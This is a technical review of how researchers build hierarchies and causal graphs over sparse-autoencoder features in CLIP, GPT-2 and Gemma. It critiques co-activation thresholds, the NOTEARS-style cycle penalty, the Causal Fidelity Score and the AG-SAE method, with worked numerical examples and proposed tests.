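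| SAE | Concepts in graph | Edges | Concepts at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| Grouped | 974 | 2,641 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE, fixed hierarchy | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |

The ordinary TopK SAE already produced sensible groups, in which child features were usually more specific than their parents and similar to one another. But the activation strengths of parents and children were inconsistent, and an active parent often had no active child. The grouped SAE was no better. Nested dictionaries made activations more consistent but produced mostly abstract features, with no clear difference in generality between parents and children.

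Nested sparsity gave the best results overall and the only hierarchy with many concepts below the second level. For instance, "birds" led to chickens, which led to roosters, hens and eggs. However, the clear step from general to specific came between the first two levels, which makes the extra depth less impressive. Siblings in this graph also had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.32, compared with 0.02 for TopK, and about 1,700 features had an overlap above 0.5 with their closest sibling. Some of the lower levels may therefore consist of near-duplicates.

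H-SAE shows why co-activation alone is not enough to judge a hierarchy. Its design ensured that parents and children were active together, but the children often had no coherent meaning, and in nearly all pairs the parent was more specific than the child. One parent represented kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either.

The results were broadly similar for DINOv2, an image network trained without text, and for the image activations of Gemma 4 E2B, which suggests that the problems come mainly from the SAEs. The graphs were also similar in size across training runs. Grandien and colleagues take this as a sign of stable structure, but graphs of the same size can have different edges, and Li's experiments with retrained SAEs give reason to check whether the edges also match.

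### Absorption that leaves both features active

The threshold of 0.9 excludes much of the ordinary, "hard" absorption. If "racket" keeps "tennis" from activating, the pair never enters the graph and isn't counted as a failure. Nearly all the remaining pairs satisfy the requirement that an active child imply an active parent, because the researchers selected them for it.

Grandien and colleagues found that many of these pairs had a "soft" form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child strengthens. This can also happen in the tennis example. Suppose the racket feature adds (0.5, 1) for each unit of strength, and a photograph has the activation (1, b), where b is the strength of the racket. The racket feature supplies 0.5b of the "tennis" part, so the tennis feature supplies the remaining 1 − 0.5b. As b rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the tennis feature falls from 0.75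 to 0.25, although the photograph still contains the same amount of tennis.

In every kind of SAE with a graph, many parents had this negative relation with their children, even where the average relation was positive. A child can sometimes be legitimately stronger than its parent. For example, a network may have stronger evidence that a picture shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken. But this would not explain why the parent weakens as evidence for the child grows. Grandien and colleagues conclude that absorption systematically damages hierarchies, and suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent parents and children might be more useful than a sparser one without them.

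### Data with a known hierarchy

Nobody knows the true concepts in CLIP, so it is hard to tell whether an arrow is missing because of the SAE. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating activations from 16,384 known concepts, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. It arranges 10,880 of them in 128 trees. A child can be active only if its parent is, its strength rises with the parent's, and no two children of the same parent are active at once. Concepts in different trees are correlated more weakly.

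They trained SAEs with 4,096 features, fewer than the number of concepts, because they expect SAEs for real language models to have fewer features than concepts too. They then measured how accurately each feature detected its best-matching concept, using F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and misses. Matryoshka SAEs, which have nested dictionaries, scored highest, at about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the true labels of the 4,096 most common concepts averaged 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not extract.

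Errors of this size can remove true edges. If a parent feature misses 12% of its concept's occurrences at random, the measured share of the child's inputs that activate the parent falls from 100% to 88%, which is below the 0.9 threshold for keeping the edge.

Stronger correlations between concepts made the SAEs slightly worse at detecting them but better at reconstructing the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso link this to earlier findings that SAEs merge correlated concepts into a single feature. Merging is a particular problem for a co-activation graph because the pairs of concepts that should have the strongest edges are the most likely to become one node.

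Good reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to choosing an SAE for a graph. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the synthetic activations best but matched the true concepts poorly. With CLIP, they left only 6% of the variation unexplained, compared with 11% for TopK, yet produced no graph. Nested dictionaries did best on the synthetic concepts but gave a weak hierarchy for CLIP, so good features may not be enough to get good edges. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score only the features. But their data include the true parent of every concept in the trees, so researchers could also use the benchmark to count how many directed edges a method gets right.

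## A directed graph over a language model's concepts (March 2026)

Co-activation graphs either compare concepts two at a time or leave out directions. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) fit a linear structural equation model (SEM) to all the concepts at once and describe its arrows as causal dependencies. The concepts are features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) discovered in GPT-2 Medium. Meherab and colleagues contrast their method with TCAV and concept bottleneck models, which both need named concepts, but their experiments include neither, so the results do not show whether discovered concepts give a better graph than named ones.

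### From questions to 64 concepts

The data are 300 questions each from ARC-Challenge (school science), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions with unstated intermediate steps) and LogiQA (logic puzzles). Meherab and colleagues run each question through GPT-2 Medium, record the residual stream at layer 12 of 24, and average it over the tokens to get one list of 1,024 numbers per question. Averaging loses the order of the words, and the recordings are of the model reading a question, not working through an answer. The graph therefore does not record reasoning steps, despite the paper's title.

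A TopK SAE then describes each list using 13 of its 256 features. Its training loss penalizes covariance between features, which is awkward because the next stage looks for linear relations between them. The reconstruction error fell only from about 1.0 to 0.45 during training, so the features leave out much of the activation.

For each collection, Meherab and colleagues keep the 64 features that are active most often and learn a separate graph over them. They don't name the features, so readers can't judge whether an arrow between two of them makes sense. The hubs of the StrategyQA graph, for example, are labeled only C18, C40 and C22.

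The average question is 22.6 words long in ARC-Challenge and 9.6 in StrategyQA, but close to zero in LogiQA, because that dataset stores the context in separate fields. If GPT-2 received these question texts, the LogiQA graph describes almost empty inputs. Meherab and colleagues nevertheless find that graph the most chain-like of the three and link this to sequential deduction.

### Fitting the equations

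Let C be a table with one row per question and one column per concept. The SEM predicts each concept as a weighted sum of the others:

c_j ≈ Σ_i W_ij c_i

W_ij is the weight of the arrow from concept i to concept j. Training chooses the weights that minimise

‖C − CW‖² + 0.02 Σ|W_ij| + 0.05 h(W)

The first term is the squared prediction error, the second penalises having many arrows, and h(W) penalises cycles. Meherab and colleagues fix the weight from each concept to itself at zero, because otherwise each concept could predict itself perfectly.

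The method has little data for the number of weights it must learn. The 64 chosen concepts have 64 × 63 = 4,032 possible arrows, each with its own weight. With 13 active features per question, 300 questions give at most 3,900 non-zero strengths, and these are spread over all 256 features.

The equations are also linear, while GPT-2 is not. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest non-linear equations as a next step.

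### A penalty that is zero only without cycles

The number of possible DAGs grows so fast with the number of nodes that searching through them is impractical. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced the search with a smooth function that is zero exactly when a graph has no cycles. (This is a different Zheng from the one who recovered concepts using class labels.) Their method, NOTEARS, can then adjust all the weights together using gradients. For d nodes, the function, of which the loop penalty used by Dominici and colleagues is a later variant, is

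h(W) = trace(e^(W∘W)) − d

Squaring the weights prevents positive and negative ones from cancelling. The exponential of a table A is the sum I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, and each diagonal entry of Aᵏ adds up all the routes of k arrows from a node back to itself.

For example, two nodes might be joined by an arrow of weight a in one direction and an arrow of weight b in the other. Two steps lead back to the start, so both diagonal entries of A² are a²b². With a = b = 0.5, each entry is 0.0625 and the A² term contributes (0.0625 + 0.0625)/2 = 0.0625. Longer routes around the same loop raise h to 0.063. If b is zero, no route leads back to the start, so h is zero however large a is.

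Meherab and colleagues call their penalty the DAGMA penalty, but the formula they print is the NOTEARS one. Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022), in *DAGMA*, use a logarithm of a determinant instead:

h(W) = −log det(sI − W∘W) + d log s

where s must exceed the largest absolute eigenvalue of W∘W. With s = 1, the two-node loop gives −log(1 − 0.0625) = 0.065. Both functions are zero only for a DAG, but Bello and colleagues found theirs better at detecting long cycles and about ten times faster to compute. An appendix to *Causal Concept Graphs* confirms that the method uses the matrix exponential.

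The change of penalty matters less than how strictly the method enforces it. NOTEARS penalizes cycles more and more heavily until h falls below a tolerance such as 0.00000001, then removes weak arrows. Meherab and colleagues keep the penalty factor at 0.05 throughout, and their final graphs have h between 0.00051 and 0.00057, which they call effectively zero. A loop of two arrows with weight 0.15 each also gives h = 0.0005, and their score counts any arrow with a weight above 0.01, so these values do not guarantee that the graphs are acyclic. A direct search for cycles could settle the question.

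The graphs have 226 to 260 arrows. Meherab and colleagues report densities of 5.5 to 6.3%, which match dividing the number of arrows by all 4,096 cells of the 64 × 64 table. A DAG can have at most one arrow between each pair of nodes, so the maximum is 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 arrows. The graphs have 11.2 to 12.9% of that maximum.

### The Causal Fidelity Score

To evaluate the graphs, Meherab and colleagues set concepts to zero and compare the effects. For concept i, they take the concepts it points to with a weight above 0.01, and average the changes in their predicted values:

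Δ_i = average over those concepts j of ‖change in the predicted c_j when c_i = 0‖₁

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes over all the questions. Because the equations are linear, each change is W_ij times the strength of concept i, so Δ_i equals the average outgoing weight times the concept's total strength.

The Causal Fidelity Score (CFS) pairs the 20 concepts that have the most outgoing arrows with 20 random concepts. It divides the first effect in each pair by the second and averages the ratios:

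CFS = average of min(Δ_chosen / max(Δ_random, 0.001), 10)

Suppose that "wheel" and "road" each have a total strength of 40. "Wheel" has one arrow of weight 0.5, so Δ = 20, and "road" has one of weight 0.25, so Δ = 10. "Siren" has no outgoing arrows, so Δ = 0. Pairing "wheel" with "road" gives a ratio of 2. Pairing it with "siren" gives 20/0.001 = 20,000, which the formula caps at 10. The score for the two pairs is (2 + 10)/2 = 6.

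These are the reported scores, averaged over five random seeds:

| Questions | Arrows | Share of 2,016 | Causal graph | "ROME" | SAE only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 226 | 11.2% | 5.73 | 3.49 | 2.55 | 1.03 |
| StrategyQA | 260 | 12.9% | 5.46 | 3.21 | 2.40 | 1.03 |
| LogiQA | 234 | 11.6% | 5.77 | 3.45 | 2.49 | 1.03 |
| Average | | | 5.65 | 3.38 | 2.48 | 1.03 |

The "SAE only" baseline chooses the strongest features, and the "ROME" baseline chooses those whose strength varies most. Meherab and colleagues describe both as lightweight adaptations. The original ROME procedure, causal tracing, corrupts a model's input and then restores individual activations to see which ones bring back the right answer. Ranking features by variance involves no such intervention, so outperforming the "ROME" baseline is not evidence that the graph does better than causal tracing.

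All the differences are statistically significant over 15 paired runs, which shows that the score is repeatable but not that it measures GPT-2. Meherab and colleagues never run the model again after recording the activations. Questions were easier to tell apart at layer 18, but they chose layer 12, partly so that interventions could affect more of the later layers. The score uses none of those later layers. It compares one set of numbers calculated from W with another, so it would be the same even if the arrows had nothing to do with how GPT-2 works.

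### Concepts without outgoing arrows

The way concepts are chosen for the score also favours the graph. Δ is an average, so a concept with ten outgoing arrows doesn't necessarily have a larger effect than a concept with one, but a concept with no outgoing arrows has an effect of zero. Choosing the concepts with the most arrows avoids these zeros, which are common among the random concepts.

A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every concept with outgoing arrows has the same effect, so that the graph identifies no concept as more influential than another. The score then depends only on the share of concepts that have no outgoing arrows:

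| Share without outgoing arrows | Score when every target has arrows | Score when targets are random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 3.25 | 2.44 |
| 50% | 5.50 | 2.75 |

Meherab and colleagues write that most random concepts have no outgoing arrows. That alone could produce a score of about 5.5, close to the 5.65 they report. They also argue that the limit of 10 makes their result an underestimate because it can only lower a ratio, but a ratio that reaches the limit because its denominator is zero gives little information about the size of the effect. They propose drawing random concepts only from those with outgoing arrows, which would remove the problem and could be done with the existing graphs.

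The random baseline is also puzzling. If many concepts had no outgoing arrows, random targets should usually score well above 1, as in the last column, but the reported figure is 1.032 with a standard deviation of 0.034 on all three collections. Three different graphs would be very unlikely to agree to three decimal places, so this baseline was probably not measured separately on each graph.

The same effect makes the ablations, in which Meherab and colleagues change one part of the method at a time, harder to interpret. Removing the penalty on cycles lowered the score to 4.2, which they take as evidence that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. But without the penalty, arrows can run both ways between two concepts, so fewer concepts may lack outgoing arrows. In the simplified calculation, the score would fall from 5.65 to 4.2 if the share of concepts without outgoing arrows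 fell from 52% to 36%. They also tried 5, 13, 25 and 50 active features, and the score was highest with 13. It was stable for sparsity factors between 0.005 and 0.05, but a factor of 0.1 left fewer than 50 arrows and brought the score close to the SAE-only baseline.

These tests all score the graph on the same 300 examples per collection used to train the SAE and fit the graph, so the graph could include chance patterns in those questions. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) uses a better check on another graph of a language model's concepts, testing whether a concept's parents predict it better than other sets of concepts do. It uses cross-validation, which fits the predictor on some examples and tests it on others. That would detect arrows that come from chance patterns, but it is weak evidence about direction, because effects can also predict their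 causes.

Meherab and colleagues describe the graphs as stable across seeds, but they report the spread of the scores, which does not show that the arrows match. The similar graph sizes that Grandien and colleagues found do not show this either.

### Arrows that follow the variance

Even with unlimited data, least squares may choose the direction of an arrow for the wrong reason. In the invented counts from the background section, "wheel" was active on 400 images, "truck" on 200, and both on 190. Suppose each has strength 1 when active. Without an arrow, the squared error is 400 + 200 = 600. An arrow from "truck" to "wheel" can reduce it by 190²/200 = 180.5, and an arrow from "wheel" to "truck" by only 190²/400 = 90.25. Since the graph can have only one of them, least squares picks "truck" → "wheel" because "truck" is active on fewer images, even though the ablation in that example showed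 that "wheel" helps to compute "truck".

If we double the strength of "truck" to 2 wherever it is active, "truck" → "wheel" still removes 180.5, but "wheel" → "truck" removes 380²/400 = 361, so the arrow reverses. The network hasn't changed, and an SAE could double a feature's strength and halve the length of its direction vector without affecting the rebuilt activation.

*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that this weakness had made NOTEARS and similar methods look better than they were. With two variables, least squares always draws the arrow from the one with the smaller variance to the one with the larger. In simulated data, variance usually increases along the arrows, because each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds noise of its own. The paper defines "varsortability" as the share of directed paths that lead from lower to higher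 variance. It averaged above 0.94 in the paper's simulations, whereas a value of 0.5 would mean that variance gave no information about the arrows' direction.

They then wrote a simple baseline that sorts the variables by variance and predicts each one from those before it, and it matched NOTEARS. When they standardised the data, giving every variable a variance of 1, NOTEARS became far less accurate. In a real dataset on proteins, varsortability was only 0.57.

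Other researchers found the same dependence on scale. Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, warn that the direction becomes random when variances are similar. Seng, Zečević and colleagues (2022), in *Tearing Apart NOTEARS*, changed the variances to control which graph NOTEARS returned, and this worked even when they could change only some of them.

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, agree that the method fails on standardised data but dispute the explanation. They give an example with three variables in which variance increases along every arrow and the wrong graph still gets a better least-squares score. In their view, the method works when the noise terms have nearly equal variances, and standardising destroys that equality. In simulated graphs with 50 variables, the largest noise variance after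 standardising averaged about 2,079 times the smallest. This explanation is no more reassuring for a graph of SAE features, because there is no reason to expect the noise terms of 64 features to have similar variances.

Standardisation does not always destroy accuracy completely. *Composable Causality* (2026) reports that the F1 score of DYNOTEARS, a version for time series, fell from 0.99 to 0.82 after standardisation, and from 1.00 to 0.44 in one case. But a method that put the variables in random order and then fitted the equations scored 0.79, so little of the remaining accuracy came from finding the right order.

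Variance ordering could also be part of the reason the strongest features got a low score in Causal Concept Graphs. Meherab and colleagues attribute the score to these features being downstream of the concepts that drive the computation, but least squares tends to put strong features downstream whether or not they belong there. This can't be the whole reason, because the features with the highest variance should be affected in the same way, and they scored somewhat better.

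Meherab and colleagues do not discuss the scale of their features or report standardising them. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) recommend testing causal discovery methods by deliberately breaking their assumptions. A simple test of this kind would be to standardise the 64 strengths, fit the graph again and count how many arrows reverse. Arrows that survived would not depend on the original scale, but they could still be wrong. In *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found another pattern that standardising does not remove. In many simulated graphs, variables further along the arrows are related to more of the other variables, so an algorithm can recover much of the order by counting correlations. Success on such graphs is therefore limited evidence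 that a method will work on SAE features.

### Testing the arrows in GPT-2

The current arrows join features of the same layer, like those of Song and colleagues, so they cannot be steps of GPT-2's computation, whatever scale is chosen. An arrow can represent only a linear relation between the strengths of two features across questions, which is a refined form of co-activation. Meherab and colleagues list the use of a single layer as a limitation and suggest graphs that span several layers.

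A researcher could test such a graph directly by training a second SAE at a later layer, such as layer 18. They would use one set of questions to fit equations that predict the later layer's features from those at layer 12. They would then remove a layer-12 concept from the running model and check whether the equations predict the effect on new questions.

A suitable way to remove the feature, given in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), is to subtract its strength times its direction from the residual stream and then run the remaining layers. Since these features describe an average over tokens, the researcher could subtract the same amount from every token, which lowers the average by that amount. Subtraction also leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) does in its ablations. This matters because the SAE misses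 so much of the activation.

The experiment would require little compute. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that a network is a deterministic causal model, so one run gives the exact effect of a fixed intervention on a fixed input. Removing each of 64 concepts from each of 300 new questions would take at most 19,200 runs of a small model.

For each pair of concepts, the researcher would compare the predicted change at layer 18 with the measured one. The results would support the arrows if they predicted the changes more accurately than either assuming no change or using simple co-activation. Pairs without an arrow should show little change. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* also suggests a fairer control than the random concepts in the CFS, because it compares the chosen features with others that are active about as often and as strongly.

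A test of an arrow should measure the later concept as well as GPT-2's final answer. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) removed features for particular names at layer 9 of GPT-2. On prompts where a feature's name was the correct answer, removing that feature lowered the model's preference for the name by an average of 0.67, from 3.71. Even with fifteen such features removed, the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts, apparently because it had other routes to the answer. An arrow could therefore correctly show that a later concept depends on an earlier one, even if removing the earlier one hardly ever changed what GPT-2 wrote.

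## Learning the concepts and their graph together (September 2026)

Meherab and colleagues trained their SAE first and then fitted a graph to its features. A graph made this way can't correct faults in the dictionary. For example, if absorption keeps the "tennis" feature inactive on photographs of rackets, no later step can recover the arrow between "tennis" and "racket". Several groups have therefore tried to learn features and their relations at the same time.

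### One parent per feature

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) attached a small SAE to each feature of a larger one. The small SAE runs only when its parent feature is active, and only one of its features can be active at a time. The design follows earlier evidence that language models represent "corgi" as the sum of a "dog" direction and a direction for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Grandien and colleagues reported that the child features in this architecture, the H-SAE, often had no clear meaning.

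*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similarly named HSAE with four dictionaries of increasing size. Every 5,000 training steps, the method assigns each feature's parent by choosing the most similar feature in the next smaller dictionary, leaving the 20% with the weakest matches unassigned. A loss pulls each parent's contribution to the reconstruction towards the sum of its children's. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for time had children for daily and longer timescales, and the daily one had children for "today", "day" and parts of the day. Parents and children agreed better than in a forest built afterwards from separately trained SAEs, but the loss directly rewards that agreement. A language model also accepted more of the pairs as real hierarchies, which is more informative.

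Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, switch a child feature off whenever its parent is inactive. They show that unrelated features can also meet this condition. In one SAE, a feature for words such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active wherever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was, so the political feature looked like its child. They therefore also require the parent's direction to point towards the child's concept, which they locate with a linear classifier. The rigid tree leaves many features dead, and some of its parent-child pairs still fail the second requirement.

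None of these trees can represent a fire engine as both a truck and an emergency vehicle, because each feature has at most one parent.

### Choosing a complete set of parents

*When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Adaptive Graph SAE (AG-SAE), which removes this limit. AG-SAE starts from ordinary SAEs and chooses parents for every feature. It then trains the dictionary with a loss based on those choices, redistributes content that children share with their parents, and adds features for what remains unexplained. Then it chooses all the parents again and repeats the cycle.

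For each feature c, the method compares complete sets of up to three parents instead of judging one edge at a time. Let z_i be the strength of feature i and d_i its direction, so that z_i d_i is what the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. A set P must first cover the child:

P(all features in P active | c active) ≥ 0.40

This is much looser than the thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 in the co-activation hierarchies, though it requires all the parents to be active at once. The parents' contributions must also add up to something close to the child's. With E denoting an average over inputs where c is active, the representation score is

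S_rep = 1 − E‖z_c d_c − Σ_{p∈P} z_p d_p‖² / E‖z_c d_c‖²

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the empty set. Shen and colleagues set the minimum score based on the scores of random and deliberately wrong parents. A parent set must also score at least 0.001 higher than each of its smaller subsets and every other candidate set of the same size.

Finally, the child must add something that its parents lack. Let Err(S) be the smallest squared error with which the features in S can rebuild the whole activation, when each feature's strength may be multiplied by a non-negative constant. Measured on inputs where the child and all its parents are active, the added value is

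S_add = [Err(P) − Err(P ∪ {c})] / Err(∅) ≥ 0.0003

Suppose that "fire engine" has the direction (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and strength 3 wherever it is active, so it contributes (2, 2, 1). On the same images, "truck" contributes (2, 0, 0) and "emergency" contributes (0, 2, 0):

| Candidate parents | Sum of contributions | Squared difference from the child | S_rep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 9 | 0 |
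| "truck" | (2, 0, 0) | 5 | 0.44 |
| "emergency" | (0, 2, 0) | 5 | 0.44 |
| Both | (2, 2, 0) | 1 | 0.89 |

If the minimum score is 0.5, the parents pass only as a pair. If both parents are active on 90 of the 100 images with "fire engine", coverage is 0.9. If the whole activation is (4, 4, 1), the parents alone can rebuild (4, 4, 0), with an error of 1. Adding the child reduces the error to zero, so the added value is 1/33 = 0.03, well above its minimum.

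The comparison rule can also reject true parents. If the dictionary contained a second feature identical to "truck", two pairs would tie at 0.89, neither would score 0.001 higher than the other, and "fire engine" would have no parents.

The method assigns the accepted sets in order of their representation scores and skips any set that would create a cycle, so the result is always a DAG.

### Training with the graph

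With the graph fixed, training minimises the reconstruction error plus

λ × mean over features with parents of [λ₁L_support + λ₂L_preference + λ₃L_coverage + λ₄L_added]

L_support is low when the parents predict what the rest of the child's dictionary leaves unexplained. L_preference penalises the chosen set of parents if rival sets predict the same remainder nearly as well, and L_coverage penalises parents that are inactive when the child is active. L_added applies when less than 15% of the length of the child's direction is specific to the child. Together, these terms contribute about 3% of the training gradient.

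To deal with absorption, the method divides the child's direction into parts that lie along its parents and a remainder r_c:

d_c = Σ_{p∈P} δ_cp d_p + r_c, with every δ_cp ≥ 0

For "fire engine", both coefficients are 2/3 and the remainder is (0, 0, 1/3). Moving the shared content to the parents would raise their strengths from 2 to 4 and leave the child with (0, 0, 1). The total would still be (4, 4, 1), but the parents' sum would no longer resemble the child. The representation score would fall from 0.89 to −32, so the edge would disappear in the next round.

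During training, AG-SAE writes the child's direction as a mixture of its parents' directions plus a remainder, so adjusting the shared part also adjusts the parents. After training, it converts the result back to an ordinary feature that still contains the shared part, so the transfer is not literal.

The representation score is therefore higher for features that repeat one another's content. In the main experiment, each of AG-SAE's four dictionaries rebuilds the whole activation separately, and 99.67% of the edges join features in different dictionaries, so most edges connect two descriptions of the same activation. If a dictionary cleanly separated "dog" from what distinguishes a corgi, as Muchane and colleagues intended, the true parent features could get negative scores.

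The next step looks for a consistent direction in the part of the activation that a child's dictionary fails to rebuild when the child and all its parents are active. If fire engines always leave the same part unexplained, the missing concept might be a ladder. The method reuses an existing feature if one fits and otherwise creates a new one. It accepted 12,245 such updates in the first round of the main experiment and 12 in the last.

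The cycle stops when at most 5% of the parent sets change and the features' contributions change by at most 10%. After five rounds, the changes were 3.06% and 9.25%. Shen and colleagues prove that the graph eventually stops changing if the features converge and no choice between parent sets is a near tie. They do not prove that the features will converge or that the stable graph will be correct.

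### A test with known parents

Shen and colleagues adapted the generator of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso to create data from 24 features in 24 dimensions. Eight features had no parents, eight had one and eight had two, and a child could be active only when all its parents were. The researchers also listed 32 tempting mistakes, such as an edge from a grandparent or only one parent of a pair:

| Method | Features found, of 24 | Correct sets of zero / one / two parents, of 8 each | Mistakes avoided, of 32 |
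|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 24 | 8 / 0 / 0 | no graph |
| Matryoshka SAE | 19 | 8 / 0 / 0 | no graph |
| Tree SAE | 10 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 28 |
| HSAE | 23 | 8 / 2 / 0 | 25 |
| AG-SAE | 24 | 8 / 8 / 8 | 32 |

Few methods for discovered concepts can offer a perfect result against a known answer, as this one does. But the data suit the method, because related features had correlated directions and shared variation in strength, which helps parents resemble their children. If the true directions had been perpendicular, the representation score would have rejected every true parent. The plain SAE also found all 24 features, so the test can't show that learning the graph improves the dictionary. Applying the parent selection to the plain SAE's features would have shown whether joint training was needed.

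Real layers probably contain many more features than dimensions. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. Most configurations included parent-child pairs. No SAE recovered the full dictionary, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect. In the best configuration, only 3.6% of features had a match with cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Shen and colleagues required only 0.80 and used a different sparsity rule, so the results are not directly comparable, but recovery is harder when features far outnumber dimensions.

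### Graphs of Gemma's features

The main experiment used 100 million activations from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and 30,720 features. In the final graph, 65% of features had no edges, 5,421 had one parent and 1,670 had two or three. The longest path had eight edges.

One feature responded to appellants in court cases, and its three parents responded to appellate phrases, forms of the word "appeal", and parties to litigation. In 4.9 million tokens of new text, all three parents were active 448 times, and the child was active 442 of those times. The child was active only 42 times when the parents were not all active. The three parents together predicted the child's contribution with a score of 0.55, compared with 0.45 for the best pair and 0.25 for the best single parent. A tree would have had to discard two relations that clearly help to predict this feature.

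Shen and colleagues then sampled up to 1,600 relations per method and applied three tests. The prediction test asks whether the parents predict the child on new text better than smaller or alternative sets do. The added-value test asks whether the child still improves the reconstruction. For the meaning test, the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B judged whether the child was a special case or combination of its parents, without knowing which method had produced the relation. The table gives the percentages that passed:

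| Method | One parent: prediction / added value / meaning | Several parents: prediction / added value / meaning | All three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 99.8 / 97.0 / 76.9 | 97.0 / 91.9 / 75.0 | 69.6 |
| Plain SAE, graph added afterwards | 71.5 / 75.5 / 69.1 | 32.6 / 65.8 / 58.3 | 40.6 |
| Matryoshka SAE, DAG added afterwards | 60.4 / 66.3 / 30.4 | 35.4 / 57.0 / 35.0 | 25.4 |
| HSAE | 92.9 / 92.1 / 56.9 | not possible | 51.1 |
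| Tree SAE | 24.6 / 24.1 / 23.3 | not possible | 18.8 |

AG-SAE selects edges and trains features using criteria similar to the prediction and added-value tests. High scores on new text therefore show that the relations are not accidents of the training data, but not that the definition of a parent is right. The meaning test is more independent because training does not use its judgements. On that test, AG-SAE's lead over the plain SAE falls from 28 percentage points to 8 for single parents, and from 64 to 17 for several parents. The judge rejected about three quarters of Tree SAE's relations, so it was not simply approving everything.

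Results depend heavily on the choice of test. Cao and colleagues, using their own requirement about directions, found that Tree SAE learned far more valid pairs than its rivals in GPT-2 small, but it came last in Shen and colleagues' comparison.

AG-SAE gave similar results on biomedical text and on Qwen3.5-2B, where 61% to 72% of relations passed all three tests. The graph is therefore not specific to one model or collection of text.

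### What each step contributes

Shen and colleagues kept one dictionary fixed and compared parent sets chosen as a whole with sets assembled from separately chosen edges. Choosing the parents together raised the share of multi-parent relations that passed the prediction test from 34.8% to 66.1%. One round of dictionary training then raised it to 73.3%. Most of the gain in this comparison therefore came from choosing parents together, which researchers could also do after training an ordinary SAE. Shen and colleagues did not report results of the meaning test for these versions.

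Realignment has more independent support, because a standard test of absorption checks it against the known first letters of words, not AG-SAE's edge criteria. In this test, a single realignment reduced measured absorption from 42.1% to 28.1%, with almost no change in reconstruction or sparsity. It resolved 10,817 of the 15,306 cases the test had identified. After full training, absorption was 9.2%, compared with 51.4% for the plain SAE. But HSAE reached 10.2% with one parent per feature, so low absorption doesn't require several parents per feature.

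### Adding and removing features

Shen and colleagues also tested whether individual features control Gemma's output. For each letter of the alphabet, they selected the feature that best detected words beginning with it, then added or removed that feature on 416 new prompts. They measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter relative to the other 25:

| Intervention | Plain SAE | AG-SAE | Letters with a larger effect in AG-SAE |
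|---|---|---|---|
| Add the feature | 4.22 | 4.79 | 24 of 26 |
| Remove the feature | 3.23 | 3.91 | 21 of 26 |

Random directions of the same size changed the score by at most 0.14 on average. The researchers also trained three copies of the same SAE for another 40,000 steps and followed 13 features. For each feature, they took the smaller of its gains in the two interventions. These smaller gains averaged +0.87 with AG-SAE training, and −0.22 and −0.16 with two versions of ordinary training. Extra training alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

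These results are independent of the edge criteria, which do not use Gemma's output. They are good evidence that AG-SAE training produces features with stronger effects, but they concern single features. None of the comparisons used a deliberately wrong graph, so we don't know whether the improvement depends on the right parents. Training another copy with shuffled parents would test this.

No experiment removes a parent concept and measures how its child changes. Even if one did, and the child weakened, that might only reflect the overlap between the two concepts' directions, as with "wheel" and "truck" read at the same layer.

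Shen and colleagues intend an edge to mean that the child is a more specific concept within its parents' scope. But the method measures co-activation and similar content, and the language model classified about a quarter of the sampled relations as not hierarchical. The edges are therefore best treated as proposals that one concept is a special case of others, not as steps in Gemma's computation or causes in the world.
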